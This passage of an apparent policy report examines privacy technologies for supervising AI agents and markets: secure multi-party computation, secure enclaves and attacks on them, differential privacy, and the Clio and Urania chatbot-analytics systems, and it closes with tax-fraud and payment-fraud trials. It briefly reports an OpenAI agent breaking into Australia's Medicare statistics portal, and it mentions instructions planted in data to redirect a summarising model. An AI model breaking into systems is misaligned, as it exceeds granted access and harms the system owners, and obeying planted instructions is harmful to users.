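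Secure computation is more useful in the remaining proposal, which involves supervisors in different countries. Each has data on its own banks' short-term loans to and from foreign banks. Together, they could calculate a Herfindahl index of lending across a particular border without sending any bank's data abroad, where a court or new law might force its disclosure. If the index rose sharply, each supervisor could use its existing powers to inspect its own banks. Supervisors of AI agents could use the same arrangement, because a purchasing agent in one country may deal with sellers in a dozen others.

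Some organisations have used secure computation outside the laboratory. Danish farmers have traded sugar beet contracts through it since 2008, so that nobody has to trust an auctioneer with their bids. In Boston, the city and a local women's workforce council used it to study pay gaps between men and women at more than 150 companies. The study might not have happened otherwise. Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics*, note that the organisers first looked for someone to hold all the salary data, but no organisation, including a large local university, would accept the liability for a leak.

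### Calculating which banks can pay

Hastings and colleagues tried a much harder computation than a sum. In a hypothetical chain of banks, each owes $1 billion to the next. The first bank has $1 billion in reserves and the others have none. If the first bank loses 10% of its reserves, it can pay only $900 million, so the second bank can pass on only $900 million, and so on down the chain. Stress tests of each bank on its own would find one failure, but every bank except the last would default on part of its debt.

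To find out what would happen, a supervisor has to know all the debts at once. In a standard model of bank defaults, each bank pays either everything it owes or its reserves plus whatever the other banks pay it, whichever is smaller. The usual program starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It finds the banks that cannot, lowers their payments, checks whether this causes more defaults, and repeats until the list of defaulting banks stops changing.

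Secure computation cannot use this program as it stands, because the number of repetitions would reveal something about the debts. Hastings and colleagues therefore wrote a version that always repeats as many times as there are banks. For the same reason, a secure program has to carry out both branches of every "if" instruction and discard the unneeded result, so it always takes as long as it would in the worst case.

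The study used figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 21 countries in mid-2018, treating each country's banking system as a single bank. The running times for all 21 are estimates based on runs of smaller networks on one computer.

| Software | What it protects against | Estimated time for 21 participants |
|---|---|---|
| MPyC | A curious minority that doesn't cheat | About 4 minutes |
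| SCALE-MAMBA | A cheating minority | Over 30 hours |
| SCALE-MAMBA, with three participants doing the calculation for everyone | Cheating by one of the three | About 18 hours |

SCALE-MAMBA probably took about 450 times as long mainly because it protects against cheating, although the two packages differ in other ways too. Hastings and colleagues could not run a third package, EMP-toolkit, which protects each participant even if all the others cheat. For 30 banks, it produced a circuit with more than 800 million steps. They suggest that another team's system could process a circuit of that size in about 20 seconds, but the speed they cite, 5.9 billion steps in 14,700 seconds, implies about 33 minutes.

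Thirty hours would be acceptable for a monthly check on banks but useless during a five-minute price collapse. These are 2020 figures for academic software, and a well-funded version would be faster, but the overhead is still large. In 2013, Flood and colleagues put the slowdown for two honest-but-curious parties at about 10,000 times. Simple calculations were still practical at that speed, because those that normally took milliseconds took tens of seconds.

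The number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants, so Hastings and colleagues think the method could handle hundreds of participants but probably not thousands. The usual solution is to have a few organisations do the calculation for everyone. The 1,768 US brokers could each split their data into three shares and send one each to the SEC, a university and an industry body. Any one of the three would have only meaningless numbers, but two might be able to reconstruct everything by colluding, and so might a thief who broke into both. This is safer than a central store, particularly if the three delete their shares after each calculation, but less safe than having no store at all.

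### What the supervisor gives up

Flood and colleagues list false inputs first among the problems that secure computation does not solve. A platform can enter any number it likes, and because the protocol hides the inputs, nobody will notice an implausible one. Abbe and colleagues believe that firms would have less reason to lie because the protocol keeps their figures secret. This is only partly convincing, since a platform might still understate its agents' potential sales if it feared that a high total would bring new restrictions.

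The National Institute of Statistical Sciences also describes how a participant can gain by lying even when everyone wants the correct answer. Suppose platform C enters 0.9 instead of 0.3. The total comes out as 1.2, which misleads the other participants. Only C knows to subtract the extra 0.6 to get the true total.

Abbe and colleagues accept that supervisors would still need random inspections and severe penalties. The protocol can help a little. Hastings and colleagues suggest using it to check that a lender and a borrower report the same debt, much as the US audit trail compares two reports of one order. A firm could also prove that its input came from records it had already sealed with a commitment. To lie, the firm would then have had to falsify those records before it knew the question.

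Honest mistakes are a problem too. *Computing Statistics from Private Data* (Alter, Hemenway Falk and colleagues, 2018) points out that participants must clean their data and agree on names, formats and ways of linking records before they start. If one platform counted shares in thousands and the others in single shares, the total would be badly wrong, and no analyst could inspect the inputs to find out why.

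The greatest loss is in searching for unknown patterns, because somebody has to write the program before anyone sees the data. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences calls this a "massive shortcoming" that leaves exploratory analysis "almost completely precluded". It gives the example of three organisations whose data cover different ranges. Each set looks roughly like a straight line, but all three together form a curve. An analyst with all the data on one chart would see the curve immediately. A secure protocol could fit a curve too, but none of the three organisations has a reason to suggest fitting one.

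Rival shops' pricing agents may find a way to keep prices high that no person has thought of, so no one will have written a test for it. Flood and colleagues make a similar point about supervision in general, which often depends on an examiner's intuition about what to look at next. A partial solution would be to let analysts explore a small sample of records from random audits, then use secure computation to run any promising test across every firm.

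Following up a suspicious result takes another protocol. Suppose 64 platforms take part and the total of their agents' potential sales doubles overnight. The supervisor doesn't know which platform is responsible. It could ask for the total of 32 platforms, then 16, and so on, reaching a single platform in six steps. But that would reveal the platform's exact figure, and the platforms joined on the understanding that nobody would see their individual figures. The platforms could agree beforehand on a second program that names any platform above a certain limit, or the supervisor could use the total only as an alarm and then request records in the ordinary way. It would need those records anyway to reconstruct a price collapse, because a total doesn't show which order came first.

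Finally, exact results can leak information no matter how securely the participants calculate them, as the three brokers' totals did when one broker dropped out. Flood and colleagues give a similar example, in which a university department's average salary before and after a new professor joins reveals that professor's pay.

Participants cannot withdraw after seeing a result they find too revealing. Alter and colleagues suggest that the protocol could withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, ten observations. That would protect small groups, but someone could still compare two large groups that differ by one member, which could reveal that member's data. The usual solution is therefore still to add random noise to the results.

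### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data it handles. It can do the same job as secure multi-party computation much faster, because it works on the actual records rather than on shares of them.

1. The supervisor and the firms agree on a program, and an operator such as a cloud company loads it into an enclave.
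2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each firm checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
4. The firms send their records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the program and releases only the agreed result.

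*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial with Anthropic and the body that is now the UK AI Security Institute. The institute wanted to test one of Anthropic's models with biology questions it preferred to keep secret, and Anthropic did not want to hand over the model. They put the model and the questions into an enclave that would run only code both parties had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

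This speed makes the fixed-question limit less severe, because a supervisor can try a new program without waiting days for the answer. The limit still exists because the firms have to approve each program. Otherwise, an analyst could run one that prints out the records.

Enclaves require more trust than secure multi-party computation does. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that users of AMD's version have to believe that AMD put no back door in the chip, that it keeps its main keys safe, and that its built-in software has no exploitable flaws. They write that an enclave "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) says much the same about Intel's version and adds that undiscovered flaws cannot be ruled out in either.

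The signed report proves which program is running but not that the program is free of bugs. The operator can still switch the machine off or learn something from how long each step takes. Users also have to trust whoever physically holds the machine, which in most clouds is the same company whose software the enclave is supposed to keep out.

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. An attacker with physical access to a server attaches a device that reads the traffic between the processor and memory (SecurityWeek). The researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. In some cases, they extracted the keys that sign attestation reports from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). With those keys, they could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Two similar attacks had appeared a few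 weeks earlier, but they worked only on an older type of memory.

Specialists disagree about how much physical attacks on enclaves matter. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company in the field, say that enclaves were never meant to withstand such attacks, so the new results don't contradict the design. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) rejects this kind of defence because enclaves are supposed to protect data from people with physical access. Schneier's view is safer for a supervisor to plan around, because an enclave that processed every platform's records would be valuable enough for a thief to bribe a technician, and the equipment for the attack is cheap.

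*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software attack that needs no physical access and extracts the built-in secret from the first generation of AMD chips with this type of enclave. Somebody who controls such a machine could use the secret to forge a report that the machine is secure and up to date. The report would pass the firms' checks, and they would send their records to a machine whose operator could read them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation, so firms could protect themselves from it by refusing reports from those chips.

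While an enclave is working, it holds every firm's records in readable form on one machine. A successful attack would expose as much as stealing a central store of the same records, although the attacker would have to strike during the calculation. The supervisor can reduce the damage by asking firms to send only the fields that the program needs and by erasing them after each run. It could also split the data into shares among enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's chips would not be enough to expose the records, but this would make the calculation slow again.

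## Publishing statistics with differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to results. The noise hardly affects large totals, but it makes one agent's misconduct almost impossible to detect from the published figures.

### Why deleting names is not enough

A supervisor that published agents' trades or purchases for researchers to study could still expose the agents' users, even with codes in place of names. Netflix did something similar in 2006, when it released about 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, compared the ratings with reviews people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. In a sample of about 50 of that site's users, they found two whose Netflix records they could identify with near certainty. The ratings those two had kept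 private gave clues to their political views.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also calculated that an attacker could single out 99% of the records in the dataset by knowing eight of each subscriber's ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Rounding the dates would therefore not have helped much.

A purchasing history can identify its owner, just as an official could use a member of Congress's published share trades to find that member in the US audit trail. Suppose a supervisor published every purchase made by agents, with a code for each principal. A steel mill that had sold to the manufacturer three times could search for a code with purchases matching the quantities and dates of those sales. It would probably find only one, and could then see what the manufacturer had bought from everyone else and at what price. Changing the codes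 every month would limit the damage, but researchers could then follow a buyer for only a month at a time.

### The definition

Let *x* be a dataset, and let *x*′ be the same dataset with one protected unit, such as one agent, added or removed. A program *M* takes the data, adds randomness and produces a result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *E* of possible results,

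Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

One agent's presence can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ, for rare failures. Designers usually make δ tiny or zero. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives a stronger guarantee. When ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.105, so the agent can raise the chance of any result by about a tenth. The factor is 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

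Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, so the steel mill could not use its knowledge of its own sales to get around it. The guarantee also holds under any later analysis of the published result, including by an AI model, as long as nobody goes back to the original data.

Differential privacy still lets readers learn about agents in general. If the figures show that most agents running a certain piece of trading software place fake orders, a supervisor has reason to suspect any agent that runs it. Differential privacy allows this because the figures would be much the same without that agent's records.

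### Adding noise to a count

Suppose that 4,200 agents cancelled a large order within a second of placing it today, and the supervisor wants to publish the number. Adding or removing one agent changes the count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number *z*, drawn with probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|*z*|).

Values of *z* near 0 are the most likely, and positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation is √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1.

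Suppose the published figure is 4,230. The noise was 30 if the true count is 4,200, and 29 if it is 4,201. Noise of 29 is e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely as noise of 30, so a reader learns very little about whether the extra agent was there.

The figure is still useful because it falls within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. If the true count jumps by 500 the next day, the noise will not hide the change, since the chance of drawing noise that large is about 2 in 10²².

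The amount of noise depends on how much one protected unit can change the result, not on how many units there are. The earlier total of 100,000 shares came from only three brokers. If one broker could account for up to 50,000 shares, protecting a whole broker at the same ε would require noise with a standard deviation of about 707,000 shares, or seven times the total. An index of bank stress like the one Flood and colleagues proposed would have a similar problem if a few large banks dominated it.

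### How the budget runs out

Every release about the same agents uses up some of their privacy. Under the basic composition rule, the budgets add up, so 365 daily counts at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 36.5 for each agent over a year. At that level, one agent's data could change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^36.5, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, which is too loose a limit to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

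An attacker could exploit this by averaging the daily figures. If the same 4,200 agents were counted every day, the average of a year's figures would have a standard deviation of only 0.74, so the attacker could often tell 4,200 from 4,201. The basic rule somewhat overestimates the year's total. A tighter accounting method, zero-concentrated differential privacy, gives about 12 if the supervisor accepts a δ of one in a million, but that is still a weak guarantee.

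Under the basic rule, a supervisor that wanted a yearly total of 1 could use only 0.0027 a day. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 516, enough to hide the jump of 500. Publishing once a month instead would reduce the standard deviation to 17, but the supervisor would learn of the jump up to a month late.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe the opposite approach, in which the analyst first decides how accurate the answer must be and then accepts the smallest privacy loss that achieves it. If noise with a standard deviation of 100 is low enough to notice a jump of 500, each daily count has a privacy loss of 0.014, which adds up to about 5.2 over a year.

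A differentially private system must also stop analysts from exceeding the privacy budget. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google has in production that enforces this limit with secure enclaves. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may read it and how much noise they must add. A key service, also running in an enclave, gives decryption keys only to those programs and tracks how often they have used each upload. An operator who restarted the service to wipe its records would also destroy the keys, making the data unreadable.

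Normally, someone must collect the true figures before adding noise. This design also addresses that weakness, because Google's staff see only the noisy results. But it depends on the enclaves, which are open to the physical attacks described earlier. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator might learn something from the programs' timing or the length of the encrypted data.

### Choosing what to protect

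A supervisor has to decide whose influence on a published figure to hide. Suppose it publishes the daily number of orders that agents cancel within a second, and the true count is 40 million. The limits in this table are invented.

| Protected unit | Most it can add to the count | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 14 | Practically zero |
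| One agent | 1,000 | 14,000 | 0.04% |
| One principal | 200,000 | 2.8 million | 7% |
| One broker | 5 million | 71 million | 177% |

Protecting single orders requires very little noise, and it also makes the yearly privacy budget look small. Each order appears in only one day's count, so its total privacy loss over a year of releases is 0.1 instead of 36.5. But this hides only whether a particular order existed, so an agent that cancels hundreds of orders a day gets very little protection.

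Protecting each agent separately has the same weakness when one principal runs thousands of them. The combined ε for a group is at most the ε for each member times the number of members. A principal with 2,000 agents, each protected at ε = 0.1, has a combined ε of up to 200, so the published figures could reveal its strategy.

To protect the principal, the supervisor has to limit how much all of the principal's agents together can add to the published totals. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a design called DP-SPIN, which adds up each user's contributions and shrinks them in proportion if they exceed a fixed limit. Suppose a ticket reseller has 4,000 agents buying concert tickets and 1,000 buying sports tickets, and the limit is 100. The reseller would count as 80 concert agents and 20 sports agents. The totals would understate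 agent activity, especially for the largest operators, which are often the ones a supervisor most wants to measure.

The limit also requires someone to know which agents belong to the same principal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls protecting a whole user a natural fit when each user's data is already on that user's device. But the reseller's records are spread across nine retailers, so the supervisor would need a pseudonymous identifier to link them. If the reseller had registered forty shell companies, it would get forty separate limits.

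### Why one wrongdoer stays hidden

Suppose a supervisor sees only the published figures and wants to know whether a particular agent has manipulated the market. It devises a test that raises an alarm for some results and not for others. Let *E* be the set of results that raise the alarm. If the agent's misconduct is in the data, the probability of *E* is the test's detection rate. If it isn't, the probability of *E* is the false-alarm rate. Putting these into the definition gives

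detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

With δ at zero and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |

At ε = 1, a test that wrongly accuses 1% of honest agents can catch at most 2.7% of manipulators. Among 10,000 agents, ten of them manipulators, it would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch none of the ten. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no test can exceed it. Differential privacy protects a customer from a snooping official by making the customer's records hard to detect in the output, and it makes a manipulator's records equally hard to detect.

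The limit applies to comparisons between data with the agent's records and data without them. Comparing a cheating agent with the same agent behaving honestly means replacing one set of records with another, which amounts to one removal and one addition. The worst-case ε can then double, which at ε = 1 would raise the highest possible detection rate from 2.7% to 7.4%. Razeghi gives separate guarantees for the two cases.

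The limit applies only to someone who has nothing but the published figures. A supervisor with its own central store can still search the raw records, so the noise protects the agents only from outside readers. The supervisor gains safety from theft only if it gives up the raw records, and then the limit applies to it too.

### When many agents act together

The guarantee weakens when several agents do the same thing. To get from a dataset with *k* manipulators to one with none, remove them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε, so with δ at zero the limit for the whole group is

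detection rate ≤ e^(*k*ε) × false-alarm rate.

At ε = 0.1 and with 1% false alarms, the chance of detecting the reseller's forty ticket-buying agents is at most 55%. A supervisor who knows the normal count can come very close to this limit by raising an alarm whenever the published figure is at least 39 higher. This test gives false alarms 1% of the time and detects one extra agent 1.1% of the time, forty extra agents 54% of the time and a hundred extra agents 99.9% of the time.

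In practice, the supervisor would not know the normal count so exactly. If the number of ticket-buying agents varied by 200 from day to day, forty more would go unnoticed even without added noise.

The choice of protected unit matters a great deal here too. If the supervisor protects each agent, the reseller's forty agents can show up in the count. If it protects each principal and lets each one add at most 1 to the count, the reseller is as well hidden as a customer with a single agent. Similarly, if the supervisor protects each shop, a group of rival shops whose pricing agents keep prices high can still show up, depending on ε. Suppose 20 shops raise their prices together. At ε = 0.1, the noise in a count of price rises would have a standard deviation of 14, and the supervisor could easily miss them. At ε = 1, the standard deviation would be 1.4, and the 20 shops would stand out if price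 rises were otherwise rare.

### Clio and its informal safeguards

AI companies face a similar problem when they want to know how people use their chatbots without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early solution from Anthropic. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and a short summary. Analysts look at the clusters instead of the conversations.

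Clio relies on informal safeguards. The models are instructed to leave out private details at both stages. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

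Clio also helped Anthropic find misconduct that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but they came from a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. This is encouraging for a supervisor searching for unknown patterns, but in such investigations Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy safeguards, the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

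None of Clio's safeguards has a mathematical guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues thought one would be difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that layered safeguards like Clio's could leak private details. Google's Urania leaked much less at ε = 25 but gave weaker protection at ε = 50.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by three outside groups, who saw only the tool's aggregated results. One of them, the AI evaluator METR, studied about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data came from consumer accounts and left out the business customers whose agents would concern a market supervisor more.

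Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the summary included distinctive features of the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A trading firm's private software could likewise reveal the firm's identity if enough of the firm's agents appeared in the data.

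The appendix also acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out a figure the system has withheld. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration, the missing one must show high frustration. Adding noise to the figures would make this subtraction unreliable.

### Urania and what the noise costs

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to do roughly what Clio does, but with differential privacy from start to finish.

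1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A noisy clustering program finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
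5. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones. Since one conversation can affect five counts, the noise is five times as large as it would be for one.
6. A model writes a summary of the group from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so it can't reveal one, even if somebody has planted instructions in the data telling it to.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania also found. The total ε in this table is the sum of the ε values used for clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

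| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the lowest level of privacy to 300 at the highest. Even the highest level gives only a weak formal guarantee, because it allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The definition therefore does not rule out a test that detects whether a conversation was included 99% of the time, with 1% false alarms.

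Urania's summaries were also vaguer. When a user asked how to convert the last character of a file to another format, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under command-line tasks, while Urania filed it under software development and educational resources. Urania put another conversation, in which a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, in a group about AI applications and open-source technology. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but scored both systems below 1.4 out of 5 when rating them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the lost detail more than the AI judges did.

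Losing small topics is particularly damaging for a supervisor searching for unknown patterns, because a new kind of misconduct usually starts small. The keyword list may also lack a word for it. Urania can build the list from the conversations themselves, but it keeps only words that appear often enough to be selected despite the added noise.

### Newer systems in 2026

Google has since used Urania on a larger scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and measured 21 features, such as how often users asked for lighting changes. The total ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero, far stricter than any setting in the 2025 tests.

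Such a low figure was probably possible because large groups can absorb more noise and because the study used a random sample of Gemini conversations. Sampling strengthens the guarantee because any given conversation may not be in the data. For example, if each conversation has a 1% chance of inclusion and the analysis of the sample has an ε of 1, the overall ε is 0.017. But a supervisor that samples this way will also leave out most wrongdoers.

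The noise still prevented Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing the wording people used for different purposes. Their guarantee also protects individual conversations rather than whole users. By the group rule, somebody with 500 conversations in the pool would have an ε of up to 20. Liu and colleagues had left protection of whole users for future work, and Razeghi points out that Urania sets no fixed limit for a user with many conversations.

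Razeghi's DP-SPIN sets such a limit by shrinking large contributions. It also measures a list of topics chosen in advance, whereas Urania's groups can change from one analysis to the next. A supervisor comparing fake orders in March and April would need the same category in both months. Software then checks the model's written report against the published noisy figures to keep out unsupported claims that one problem is more common than another.

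*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want to answer. It identifies the attributes they involve, builds detailed categories for each and produces an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real data. On real ChatGPT conversations at ε = 1, another model using only SHIP's output answered 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 6% using only Urania's.

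The comparison favours SHIP, because SHIP is meant for questions of this kind and Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. Chen and colleagues also note that the correct answers came from categories with the same three levels as SHIP's own. The results are also a little erratic, since SHIP's accuracy fell to 53% at ε = 5, although less noise should have raised it.

SHIP's main weakness matters more for agents than for chatbots. When Chen and colleagues used it to recover the order in which conversations moved between topics, it found short sequences but missed long ones, even at ε = 10. Few people share exactly the same long sequence, and the noise hides rare ones. An agent's activity record is a long sequence of tool calls, messages and payments, so a system like this would be little use for reconstructing an event. It could still count a sequence described in advance. For example, a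 program could label each agent according to whether it had placed large sell orders, bought shares and then cancelled the orders, and the published table would need only a yes or no.

### Using statistics as leads

Supporters of noisy statistics can reply that a supervisor needs them only to decide where to look, not to accuse anyone, because it can then use its legal powers to request the records. Anthropic similarly passes aggregated signs of misuse to its Safeguards team, and Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads that need further investigation.

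Suppose the number of agents that quickly cancelled large orders in one stock jumps from 4,200 to 4,700. The count doesn't show which 500 are new, or whether they did anything wrong. The supervisor could ask brokers for all such orders in that stock on that day, or have them run a more detailed test on their own records. Either way, some honest agents would come under scrutiny. Differential privacy no longer protects an agent once the supervisor has its records.

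Finding the right stock takes more of the privacy budget. Suppose the supervisor publishes a separate count for each of 5,000 stocks, and each agent appears in only one count. At ε = 0.1, an alarm set 39 above normal would go off by mistake for about 50 stocks a day. Setting it at 124 would cut false alarms to about one every 100 days and still catch the jump of 500, but it would miss the forty agents. If each agent could appear in five counts, the noise would have to be five times as large. The alarm would then have to be set at about 620, and the supervisor would usually miss the jump of 500 too.

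Leads are good enough when the misconduct involves many protected units, somebody has thought to measure it, and firms still have the records when the supervisor asks for them. Some decisions do not require the supervisor to identify anyone. It may need only a noisy total to find out what share of trading comes from agents, or whether a new rule has reduced the number of cancelled orders.

But the added noise can hide a single serious act. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was one run among the billions that the company later reviewed. A count of break-ins that included noise with a standard deviation of 14 would have looked much the same with or without that run, so the company would have had no reason to investigate.

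## How much detection survives: trials on tax fraud and financial crime

The limit on detection described in the last section applies to a supervisor who sees only noisy published figures. Secure computation can give an exact answer about a single company, so only experiments can show how many wrongdoers it finds and what resources that takes. Researchers have run several, mostly on tax fraud and money laundering.

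### Two different comparisons

The results of protected pooling, in which a program uses many firms' records without exposing them, can be compared with two alternatives. One is no pooling, where each firm searches only its own records. The other is open pooling, where someone copies all the records into a central store and searches them there.

Protected pooling can find more than a single firm can, because it draws on more data. It cannot beat the best use of openly pooled data, since anyone with the open records could run the same calculation on them and get the same answer. So when a developer says a privacy technology improves detection, the developer is comparing it with no pooling. The improvement comes from the extra data, and the protection either leaves that improvement unchanged or reduces it.

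### The Estonian tax board

In 2013, the Estonian government wanted companies to report their sales and purchases to the tax board every month, so that software could compare what buyers and sellers declared. The board put losses from value-added tax (VAT) fraud at over €220 million a year. Companies objected to the expense and to a "super database" that a tax officer might copy before leaving for a private firm. The president vetoed the law, partly because the database would contain almost all the country's business secrets.

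*How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* describes an alternative that Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues built at Cybernetica, an Estonian company that makes secure computation software.

1. Each company splits the figures on its invoices into three random-looking shares. It sends one share each to the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state agency that runs official registers.
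2. Using only the shares, the three servers add up what each company says it sold to each partner and what the partner says it bought.
3. They flag a buyer that declares more purchases from a seller than the seller declares in sales. They also flag companies whose listed invoices come to less than, say, 30% of the sales on their tax return, and the partners of flagged companies.
4. The tax board learns only the risk scores, and then requests detailed records from the companies at risk.

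In an example from Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, company A declares sales of €10,000, but company B declares purchases of €20,000 from A. Either A is hiding sales or B is claiming tax back on purchases it never made.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the prototype on invented invoices from up to 2,000 companies. They estimated that processing a month of national data, with 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, would take ten days on about €20,000 of hardware. The board's unprotected system processed VAT returns in three days. Ten days would have met the board's requirement to finish before the next month's data arrived, but the researchers extrapolated that estimate from a test with one-fortieth as many companies.

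The protected program does the same arithmetic as an open one, so it should flag the same companies, but the trial did not test how many real fraudsters the three rules would catch.

The tax board accepted that the security was better than anything it had. Its risk analysts objected that the other two hosts would have to know and approve the tests, which the board normally keeps secret. A company that knew about a 30% limit could list 31% of its sales. But knowing the tests also let the hosts block improper queries, which was part of the protection.

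The president then allowed a revised law to pass that gave companies more time to adapt, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted system. Cybernetica has since reported that the protected version is very cheap to run on rented cloud servers. That may be true, but Cybernetica sells the software, and a lower price does not resolve the analysts' objection.

### The US-UK prize

The financial-crime track of a US-UK prize for privacy-enhancing technologies posed a harder problem. Contestants worked with artificial data modelled on SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The network's data includes the sender, receiver and amount of each payment, but only the banks know whether an account is flagged, for instance because it is new or frozen. Contestants had to use these flags to help detect suspicious payments, about one in a thousand of the total, without revealing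 the flags to the network.

*Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation* (Arora, Beams and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the winning designs, built by a team mostly from Visa Research. The design uses federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging adjustments to it instead of records.

1. The network takes a batch of past payments. For each one it calculates two possible adjustments to its model, one that would be right if the receiving account had a flag and one that would be right if it did not.
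2. The receiving bank selects the correct adjustment through a cryptographic exchange. The network doesn't learn which one the bank chose, and the bank doesn't learn what either contained.
3. The network and a separate company, the aggregator, hold shares of the chosen adjustments. They add up the whole batch, and the aggregator adds random noise.
4. The network sees only the noisy total, uses it to adjust the model, and starts the next batch.
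5. To check a new payment, the network calculates a verdict for each possible flag, and a similar exchange with the bank reveals the correct one.

The usual score for such models is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the model is set to catch more and more of the bad payments. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.001 here. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) later tried a different design on the prize's SWIFT data, giving the model more information about each account.

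| Design | Network alone | Protected pooling | Open pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | About 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Arora and colleagues kept about half of the improvement that open pooling would have brought, and Khan and colleagues kept about two-thirds. The second design has weaker protection, because its banks send numerical summaries of their accounts to the network and Khan and colleagues have not yet added anything to limit what those summaries reveal.

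At the cut-off that Khan and colleagues chose, the network alone caught 19% of the fraudulent payments with almost no false alarms. Federated learning caught 75%, and about one alarm in twelve was false. Open pooling caught 82%. The jump from 19% to 75% exaggerates the benefit of federated learning, because the network alone could have caught more fraud at a cut-off that allowed some false alarms.

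The winning design took 20 passes through the data to reach 0.70, at about an hour per pass, compared with under 100 seconds per pass for open pooling. In the prize's own test environment, which had a three-hour limit, the team managed one pass and scored 0.49, worse than the network alone.

The noise also gave only partial protection. Arora and colleagues simulated a network that already knew a fifth of the flags and tried to work out the rest from the trained model. They looked only at suspicious payments, where always guessing "no flag" would be right 82% of the time.

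| Noise added in training | Detection score | Flags guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
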